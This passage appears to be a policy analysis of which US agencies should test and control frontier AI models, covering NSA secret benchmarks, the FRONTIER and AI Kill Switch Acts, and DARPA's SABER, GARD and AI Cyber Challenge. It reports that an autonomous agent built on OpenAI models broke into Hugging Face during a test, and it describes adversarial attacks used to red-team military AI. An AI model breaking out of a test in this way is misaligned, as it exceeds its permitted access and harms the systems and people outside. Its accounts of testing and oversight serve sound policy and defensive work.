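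The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do the testing. These are private non-profit bodies that do technical work for the government under long contracts. The memo's four candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign the test to one of these centres, and the developer would give that centre direct access to the model. The centre would test the model against the classified benchmark in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would use this report to make the final decision.

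This would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, though the memo calls for a formal estimate from the Pentagon. Even the lowest of these figures is twice CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. The memo argues for spending the money on FFRDCs because they already have secure facilities and cleared staff, so they could start sooner than an office that has to acquire both.

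The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud computing services. Independent assessors test a cloud provider's security, and an agency official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can read the requirement behind an assessor's finding and dispute it. An AI developer could not do this with the classified benchmark.

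The FFRDCs would be independent of AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work, but much less independent of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and would pay for the tests. They might well catch a technical error by the NSA, but they would be less free to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

The memo also recommends that a civilian agency lead in deciding who may use the most powerful models early. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, take public comments, and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" in the federal scheme. Early access is commercially valuable, and without criteria officials may give it to firms they already know. CISA had this problem with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to bring government and industry together. The first members were largely big cloud and security vendors, and CISA's advisory committee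 later urged it to make the membership requirements clearer.

The federation's memo supports only part of the case for civilian control. Under its proposal, the public could comment on the choice of partners, but the NSA director would keep authority over classifying models. Congress could put the same system under civilian control by having the FFRDCs report to the Commerce Secretary and letting the Secretary decide how models are classified.

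### What the federal bills give each agency

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft's rules for frontier developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

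| Bill | Commerce Department | Other federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI would gain a basis in statute, license outside auditors and receive their audits and companies' accident reports | CISA would work with CAISI to help maintainers of open-source software |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | A new under secretary would write the rules, license auditors and receive incident reports; the Secretary could suspend a model | The Attorney General would enforce the duties in court; the bill names no defence, intelligence or energy agency |
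| AI Kill Switch Act | The department would advise on shutdown orders | Homeland Security would write the rules, receive reports and order shutdowns; intelligence officials would advise |

The June draft would have strengthened CAISI directly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would certify AI companies' auditors and receive their audits. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the cybersecurity provisions would have CAISI and CISA help open-source maintainers find and repair flaws, partly through controlled access to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could presumably use CAISI's staff but would not have to.

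The under secretary would have to publish draft rules and take comments on them. The first rules, on developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of auditors, would be due within 180 days of enactment. Changes to the computing threshold that determines which models the law covers would also have to go through this process and would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Developers could therefore learn of a change in advance, which they cannot do with the NSA's threshold. However, the bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

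Defence specialists could still contribute in two ways. The under secretary's rules must provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing auditors, and scientists from the NSA or the weapons laboratories would be obvious members of some panels. Auditors may also subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with special expertise. But the bill does not oblige any defence agency to help. If the under secretary asked the NSA to test a model and the NSA was too busy, or preferred not to share its methods, the bill would offer no remedy. A sponsor who wanted to secure defence advice as well as civilian control could add a duty for named agencies to answer the under secretary's requests by a deadline.

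The bill would limit what defence agencies could do outside this process. Section 8 would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The NSA could keep its voluntary testing scheme, but a bad result could not by itself justify an order to halt a release on that ground. Because the limit depends on the reason officials give, they could argue that Section 8 did not apply if they restricted a model to keep it from a foreign rival and did not claim an imminent catastrophe.

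The bill largely excludes military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal government activity, so the under secretary would not supervise how the Pentagon uses a model. The bill also makes a useful exception for new models supplied confidentially for national security reasons. The developer may delay the public safety report but must send it to the under secretary no later than the model's first use, so a civilian office would learn of the model's risks before the public knew it was in use.

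Civilian control under this bill would also be political control. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary and would have to consult that official before suspending a model, but would not have to follow the advice. A secretary who wanted to protect a company could ignore both the under secretary and the NSA. The bill makes it possible to identify who made the decision, but that person would not be independent of the White House.

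The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of these bills that expressly brings intelligence officials into a decision about a particular company. Developers would report certain incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a gap that might exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

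A specialist in testing hacking agents would probably have spotted this mistake, whether they worked at the NSA, CAISI or a private laboratory. The mistake is good evidence that civilian drafters need technical advice, but much weaker evidence that they need it from a defence agency, because the facts that revealed it were already public.

### The bills after the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January will lapse, though sponsors can introduce it again.

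LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which the House referred it on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November but has not released the full text.

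Lau and colleagues report that her revision would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These duties would take the bill further from the NSA's expertise, because developers probably know most about such work.

Public disagreement over the bills has focused more on preemption than on which agency should be in charge. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared, the Washington Examiner reported. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that stopped states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

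The choice of agency may become a dispute in Congress. The Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the department the bill would empower, while the FRONTIER Act went first to the committee that handles commerce. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Members may therefore favour the agency their committee oversees, whatever its technical merits.

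Even with large majorities, Democrats cannot pass a law alone. They need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. If all members voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House on the present count. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter rules, thinks an override would be hard without weakening the bill.

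He suggests funding CAISI through legislation that a president can hardly veto, such as government spending bills or the annual defence bill. This would be a modest step, because more money would not give CAISI the power to regulate anyone. But it would address the funding shortage that weakens nearly every proposal for civilian control, and Congress would not have to settle the argument about preemption first.

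### When only the adviser has seen the evidence

The main objection to civilian control is that it may be a formality, with the Commerce Secretary signing orders that the NSA has in effect decided. If the NSA warns the Secretary about a model on the basis of a secret test that nobody at Commerce can repeat, the Secretary must either accept the warning or reject it without being able to check it. Few officials would reject it, because they would be blamed if an attack followed, whereas an unnecessary delay would probably do them little harm.

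An adviser can also determine the outcome of a decision by staying silent. If the NSA gives advice only on request, a civilian official has to know what to ask. The NSA could discover a dangerous capability while using a model for its own work, and the official might never hear of it. Requiring the NSA to report such findings unprompted would help, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was complying.

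The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act would make it harder for a Secretary to simply pass on a secret warning. A final order to suspend a model needs a written statement of the facts and reasons. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill allows officials to remove national security details from published orders and to send Congress a classified annex, but the hearing clause has no such exception. On its face, the bill would require a Secretary who relied on an NSA test to show it to the developer.

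This would give the Commerce Department a strong reason to develop tests that it could explain in a hearing. It could also make the NSA reluctant to share its results, for fear of losing control of them. Congress could reduce that problem by letting cleared representatives of the developer read the secret evidence without taking it away. The developer's engineers would still need clearances, which take time.

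The protection is also weakest at the start. The Secretary may issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before completing the written finding and without a technical assessment. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. A secret warning could therefore keep a model off the market for several weeks with little outside scrutiny. That may be acceptable in a real emergency, but such a delay is damaging when developers release new models every few months.

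Under the bill, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the two Judiciary committees would receive each order within three days. The bill omits the intelligence committees, which have the most experience questioning the NSA. Adding them would be a simple improvement.

Other checks would work before an emergency. If the government published its threshold for review, as De Mooy recommends, the NSA could influence the result of a review but could not secretly choose who had to undergo one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to take the more basic step of publishing the existing framework. Its signatories could support that request without agreeing on which agency should lead.

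The most direct way to check an NSA warning is to have a second organisation read the secret evidence and repeat the test. CAISI could do this if it had enough cleared staff, and an Energy Department laboratory or one of the FFRDCs could do it sooner. If the second result differed from the NSA's, the Secretary would have a reason to question the warning. The second organisation could not check some evidence, such as an intercepted message suggesting that foreign hackers had found a new use for a model. The Secretary would have to trust the NSA on that, as presidents and generals often do.

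How much of the evidence the NSA controls also depends on the danger. Its control is greatest for hacking, although CAISI's unclassified cyber tests would give the Secretary something to compare with a secret result. The Energy Department, which is already civilian, holds much of the secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. Many biologists who could judge a model's knowledge of pathogens work outside government, and developers have the fullest records of how their models behave over long tasks. The Secretary would therefore seldom depend on the NSA alone for evidence about those risks.

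## The case for keeping defence agencies at a distance

Some critics would not trust the NSA with this much influence even over cyber risks. They complain that nobody outside the government can check its secret decisions, that a security agency overlooks harms to ordinary people, and that early access to models could help it spy. Another complaint is that developers and the Pentagon are judging AI by looser safety standards than defence engineers have long used. These complaints come from different people and justify keeping defence agencies at different distances.

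### Secret thresholds

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in Tech Policy Press that the June order provides too little accountability for the NSA's decisions. The order does not require that Congress receive an unclassified summary of those decisions, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok adds that nobody could obtain the benchmark or the results through a freedom of information request. Small companies, academics and journalists therefore cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently.

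The order's text in the Federal Register omits the duties, as she says, but the omission does not cancel powers that already exist. The GAO can open an audit without the president's invitation, and anyone can request records. A request for the benchmark would probably fail because freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, and judges usually defer to officials about what should be classified.

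The choice of "trusted partners" for early access is also secret. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but under the present rules the public might never learn of one. Publishing the list of partners would prevent this without revealing anything about how to attack computers.

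The secret power may already extend beyond labelling models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or explain the decisions, so readers cannot tell whether the NSA was right. Courts may be unable to tell either, because if a company complies with an informal request, there is no order to review.

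This is a strong argument against secret decisions, but civilian agencies make them too. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June under "criteria the public has never seen", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Moving a decision from the NSA to the Commerce Department would therefore not make it public.

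AI test results would be easier to make public at CAISI than at the NSA. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data and use it to set national standards. CAISI worked somewhat like this until June, and the administration could let it publish again with a simple instruction. At the NSA, someone would first have to declassify the results.

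### Inspectors general, committees and partial publication

Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that the government already has ways to oversee agencies that keep secrets. The NSA's inspector general, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, could compare the secret results of two developers and check that the agency treated them alike. This would answer Hickok's worry about consistency quite well, but it would do less to settle whether the threshold is in the right place, which is a question of policy. The inspector general's independence is also limited, because a president can remove anyone in that post. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

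The intelligence committees of Congress have cleared staff and a legal right to learn about intelligence activities, but an early sign of how well this works for AI was discouraging. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate committee, and four other Democratic senators asked the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and to three White House officials, but not to the Pentagon or the NSA (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

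The letter is only weak evidence that the committees cannot do the job. It is dated 3 August, two days after the deadline for the framework, and Warner may have wanted answers that people without clearances could read. Testing a company's model might not count as an intelligence activity that the NSA must report, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing the duty into law. According to MeriTalk, the senators told the administration that a rigorous process "requires a statutory framework". From January, Democrats will control both intelligence committees and can demand documents, which will be a better test than the letter. But even a well-informed committee could not tell a state legislator what the secret threshold is.

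Hickok accepts another reply, that publishing an attack test can do harm. But that risk is a poor reason to hide how many models the NSA has tested, how many crossed the threshold or how long the reviews took. The Director of National Intelligence has for years published annual counts of the foreigners targeted under one of the NSA's main surveillance programmes without naming them.

A civilian agency can keep some test questions secret without an intelligence agency's help. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data it withholds from developers. But a test built on an unrepaired flaw in a power grid would need stronger protection.

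Some people who want the NSA involved also support partial publication. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside it. He also wants CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". As an example, he cites the centre's public work warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

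A coalition of more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked for something similar in a letter to President Trump. They said the government must share "the parameters of the process" for reviewing frontier models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The NSA can work in the open when the subject allows it. Members of an outside consortium commented on the October guidance on runaway AI agents that the NSA helped write, ExecutiveGov reports. Openness was harder on 2 December, when the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They did not say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A bank reading the statement would know to hurry its upgrades, but not where the weakness was.

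That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, especially since the NSA also gave companies specific guidelines, according to VandeHei. Outsiders still had to trust the agencies' claim that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers had found weaknesses independently, said the danger was not immediate. This somewhat corroborates the agencies' claim, though the agencies had made their assessment together with the companies involved.

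### Harms outside a security agency's remit

Hickok objects that the order concentrates on cyber risks and never mentions privacy, civil liberties or public safety. It does not address the mass collection of personal information to train models, or those models' ability to profile people. Suppose a chatbot could infer from a user's questions that she was pregnant or had no right to live in the country. A benchmark of hacking skill would not detect this ability, however well the NSA ran it.

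EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes a related criticism of NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security agencies' own use of AI. The earlier framework banned some uses, required extra scrutiny of "high-impact" ones and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC says the new memorandum has no such framework. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too.

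EPIC's evidence shows that the rules have become narrower, but the White House made that choice. Under President Biden, the same defence and intelligence agencies had to consider privacy and discrimination. Their attention to these harms depends partly on their orders, so a defence agency's remit need not be narrow.

Civilian control would not necessarily make the rules cover more kinds of harm. The FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophes and CAISI with dangers to national security, and a model that rejected job applicants because of their race would rarely count as either. Legislators who want protection against discrimination or surveillance have to write it into the bill, whoever advises them.

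The scope argument is more persuasive about whom a bill's sponsor consults first. If the sponsor hears only from cyberattack specialists, the bill will probably consist mostly of duties that those specialists know how to test. The sponsor can correct this by asking privacy and civil rights experts to comment on the same draft. The sponsor has little reason here to refuse the NSA's advice on a clause about hacking, but has good reason not to make all safety duties depend on a model's hacking score, because models with low scores would then be exempt from the privacy duties too.

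### Early access and surveillance

The NSA both spies and defends, so when it finds a software flaw, it can either tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it for espionage. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. Testifying to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warned that the June order does not prevent the government from using early access to "hoard and exploit vulnerabilities".

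The order offers some protection by setting up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs, and by making access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" limits on use. Those limits might forbid the NSA from keeping the flaws it finds to itself, but the framework that would contain them is secret. A government panel of agencies also decides whether to disclose newly discovered flaws, under a charter published in 2017, but the order does not specify whether flaws found during model testing go to that panel. Guariglia has therefore identified a gap in the public rules, though the warning is not evidence that the NSA has hoarded anything found this way.

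A broader worry is that AI makes surveillance easier. Analysts may have time to read only a few of the millions of messages an agency might collect, but a language model can search and summarise the rest. Rather and Toomey, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, say the NSA has been one of the biggest adopters of AI for years and argue that the public should know how it uses these tools.

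Just Security finds that language models amplify two existing programmes. One operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans, through American companies without individual warrants. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under earlier court approvals. The other programme, under Executive Order 12333, permits bulk collection overseas without court supervision.

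The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. This is a promise of internal review, and no court checks whether the NSA keeps it for collection under Executive Order 12333.

But keeping the NSA away from civilian safety rules would do little to reduce this surveillance. NSPM-11 directs the agency to adopt the best models anyway, so early access only gives it a head start. The effect also depends on the type of access. DiMolfetta notes that the NSA might use a model through a company's service, install a version on government systems or receive access for security testing. An installed copy could help analysts search intercepted messages, while an account limited to testing would help them much less. None of these arrangements by itself gives the NSA the public's chatbot conversations.

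A safety law could accidentally give a defence agency access to those conversations. If developers had to send the agency incident reports, some might include what users had typed. Drafters could avoid this by requiring developers to send the reports to a civilian office, which would remove personal details before sharing them.

The NSA's power to label models might also give the government leverage over companies that resist surveillance. Guariglia told Congress that officials had demanded tools for mass surveillance and declared a company a supply-chain risk when it refused. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic had sought to exclude mass domestic surveillance of Americans from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon can apply such pressure without a role in safety rules, but a secret power to label models would give it another way to do so.

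### Military safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped much of its substance. They call this "safety revisionism" and fear it will lead the armed forces to accept AI systems that would fail established military standards.

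Their argument depends on the idea of a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was comparable to risks people accept in everyday life. Engineers also use safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective system may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, and at the highest in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the others and judge what remains against defined levels of acceptable risk.

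Engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets its threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the same term for much vaguer claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Such a claim includes no number and does not define a catastrophe. They compare using general AI benchmarks to trying to certify a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will fly or drive.

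The paper shows more clearly that AI thresholds are missing than that they are lower. It does not calculate a frontier model's failure rate and compare it with a safety integrity level. Lower thresholds are still a plausible inference, since a developer with no stated limit can accept almost any result. The authors worry that low standards will spread to civilian fields such as energy and policing, where military standards can become precedents.

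Khlaaf and Myers West's argument supports consulting defence engineers as well as keeping the Pentagon at a distance. They treat military standards as the better practice and want policymakers to preserve them. When a state bill requires "adequate" testing, people who have applied MIL-STD-882 to aircraft or missiles could usefully ask how often the safeguard may fail.

The same paper criticises how the Pentagon has treated AI. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defence, tested their general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety methods. The work then passed to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In an October 2025 article cited in his written statement, Guariglia argues that the Pentagon wants less proof that its software works. A legislator who asked the Pentagon for advice might therefore hear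 from an engineer with strict standards or from an official whose job is to get AI into use quickly.

Khlaaf and Myers West also draw on Starr to argue for limits on what experts should decide. Starr thought military organisations gave too much weight to protecting society or the state as a whole, compared with the risk to each individual. He argued that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks and elected institutions should decide which are acceptable. That principle would stop both AI companies and the NSA director from setting the threshold for acceptable risk.

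Traditional standards do not fit every part of a frontier AI bill. A safety case needs a known use, but the bill has to cover a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses. A failure rate is also hard to define when an attacker keeps changing tactics until one works. The paper treats AI systems that act on their own as largely speculative, a view that has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The paper's approach works best for a specific product, such as AI software that controls part of a power station.

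Legislators can also tighten the Pentagon's own AI standards. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put safety, ethical and legal safeguards for military AI into the defence bill for 2027. If the Pentagon applied stricter standards to its own systems, its advice to civilian drafters would be more credible.

### Which roles the objections rule out

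None of the four arguments justifies excluding defence agencies from every role. The accountability argument barely applies to published methods, because anyone can read and criticise them. The scope argument is only a reason for legislators to also look elsewhere for methods that deal with privacy and discrimination. Someone who deeply distrusts the NSA might suspect it of recommending methods with hidden weaknesses, as people have before in cryptography, but outside experts can at least look for those weaknesses.

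Advice to drafters is acceptable on similar terms. Opponents can answer advice given in a public comment or testimony, whereas a private briefing has the same problem as a secret threshold, on a smaller scale. The civil-liberties argument hardly applies to DARPA, which does not run the NSA's surveillance programmes. The standards argument supports taking advice from the department's safety engineers, provided that elected officials decide how much risk to accept.

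A defence agency could also supply a test tool, but a law should not rely on a secret tool unless independent people with security clearances can inspect it. The agency should not be able to change the pass mark on its own.

The civil-liberties argument matters most when the NSA runs the tests. Even if a civilian made the final decision and published the reasons, the NSA could learn of valuable flaws during a test and keep them secret. A law could require it to report every flaw to the clearinghouse and bar it from using test access for intelligence work. Lawmakers who doubted that the NSA would obey could have an Energy Department laboratory run the tests instead.

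The objections are strongest when the NSA decides which models the rules cover. Outsiders can't review a secret threshold, a hacking score doesn't measure other harms, and elected institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. Publishing the threshold would solve only the secrecy problem, because the NSA would still be making a policy choice.

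## What defence research knows about AI safety, and whether it transfers

The dispute over roles matters only if defence researchers know things about AI safety that civilian drafters need. DARPA is the easiest place to check, because it works more openly than the NSA, whose benchmark is secret. Anyone can read DARPA's calls for bids, download many of its tools and study the results of a contest in which AI systems searched for software flaws.

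### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme begins with a programme manager, who is a specialist in the field. Managers join the agency for a limited time, Matt Turek, the deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, said in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). The manager finds a gap in what the military can do or understand, turns it into specific problems, and pays outside researchers to work on them. If the research succeeds, DARPA hands it on, perhaps to the Pentagon's AI office or to a company that will sell it.

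By the time a legislator asks for advice, the DARPA manager who knew a programme best may therefore have left. The universities and companies that did the research will have much of the knowledge, and they may be easier to reach than DARPA.

DARPA does not compete with the companies that build frontier models, and could not afford to. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of slides for bidders, put the agency's budget at $4.1 billion and the value of Facebook's 350,000 advanced AI chips at $10 billion. The agency has more to offer people drafting safety rules on how to design tests than on how to build frontier models.

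DARPA's SABER programme is developing ways to test the AI in military vehicles and drones. Its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the work among three groups. Outside researchers develop methods of attacking AI systems and combine them into a toolkit. Research teams already working for the government supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research and development centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage.

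The supplier of a drone therefore does not score its own test. A state could copy this rule without knowing anything about drones, by barring AI developers from scoring their own safety tests. The separation in SABER is incomplete, though, because the government team also helps develop the attack methods whose effects it measures.

DARPA's leaders have seen informing policy as part of the job. Stefanie Tompkins, then its director, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) that programmes should give policymakers the information they need, because policymakers without it tend towards extremes such as a ban. But some of that information reaches only a few people. At a March 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), senators heard DARPA, Cyber Command and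 the Pentagon's AI office in closed session, then questioned a think tank and two AI companies in a public session, the only part a state legislator could read.

### Attacks that make AI misread the world

DARPA has long studied adversarial attacks, which cause an AI system to misread its surroundings. An attacker might add a faint pattern to an image, or put a specially designed sticker on a tank so that a model classifies it as a school bus. The programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed defences against these attacks. Turek said that its researchers had worked with Google, released open-source tools and given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. He called the defences "state-of-the-art". As a DARPA official, he was judging his own agency's work, but outsiders can try the tools themselves.

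SABER starts from a weakness in this kind of research, which is that most laboratory studies give the attacker a copy of the model and complete control over the images it receives. On a battlefield the light changes, the camera moves, and the attacker first has to get into the system. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Legislators therefore can't assume that the Pentagon worked out long ago how to test its own AI.

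The programme plans two nine-month exercises. In one, the testers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, they try to make small helicopter drones fail their missions. Each exercise has four experiments. The first experiment in each uses only existing attack methods, so the testers can see how much the new ones add. DARPA judges an attack by its performance, cost and the time it takes.

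The testers start without passwords, hidden ways in or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. They may still get some help. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the agency will vary how much they know about a system to find out how much difference that makes.

The programme will probably not produce useful results soon. DARPA planned for it to run 24 months, and according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the first four are for planning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for one of the outside research teams in February 2026. If the programme began around then, the first exercise is still running.

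SABER deals mainly with AI that interprets data, such as software that recognises a vehicle in a picture. It largely leaves out generative AI, including the chatbots and agents that frontier AI bills cover. Its findings on cameras and stickers will be of little use to people drafting civilian rules, but its way of measuring an attack may be very useful.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Frontier AI companies took part in the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with a federal health research agency from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model access for the final. Microsoft and an open-source security foundation lent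 experts.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with teams and organisers. Some of these researchers had competed in it. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs. Most were new but based on old ones, so that models could not reproduce the answers from their training data.

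A system proved it had found a flaw by producing an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. Proving a flaw earned up to two points and repairing one earned up to six, because a repair is worth more to the people who maintain the software. Late answers earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong ones lost points. Before the final, the organisers held three unscored rounds, and these exposed faults in their own equipment as well as in the teams' systems.

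| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The rise is impressive, but the final used different software and gave the teams more freedom in how they ran their systems than the earlier round did. CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

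DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task. This figure is based on the $359,000 that the teams spent on computing and language models during the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It excludes the cost of building the systems and the $29.5 million in prizes that DARPA (2024) announced for the whole contest. The systems later proved useful outside the contest. DARPA offered the finalists bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and they had found 83 by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

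Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the problems had been. They ran a fuzzer, an ordinary tool that feeds a program altered inputs until it fails, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Much of the winning system's lead came from its reliability, because several rivals stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a simpler system that kept running and used only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

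The findings on repairs matter more for a safety law. The researchers had two AI coding agents fix the planted flaws, then checked the repairs automatically. When people reviewed the repairs that had passed, they found that 38 per cent of one agent's and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, a law that let developers close an incident report once a fix had passed automatic tests could accept many fixes that did not work. A drafter could also require a person to review the fix.

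The contest did not depend on military secrets. The winning team came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, and the finalists had to release their systems to collect their prizes. DARPA supplied the money, the deadline and a good test with a public scoring formula. A civilian agency with enough money could do the same, and one helped run this contest.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is closer to the subject of frontier AI bills. DARPA created it with the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds university research, and runs it in collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's research plan, sets out 15 problems in three areas:

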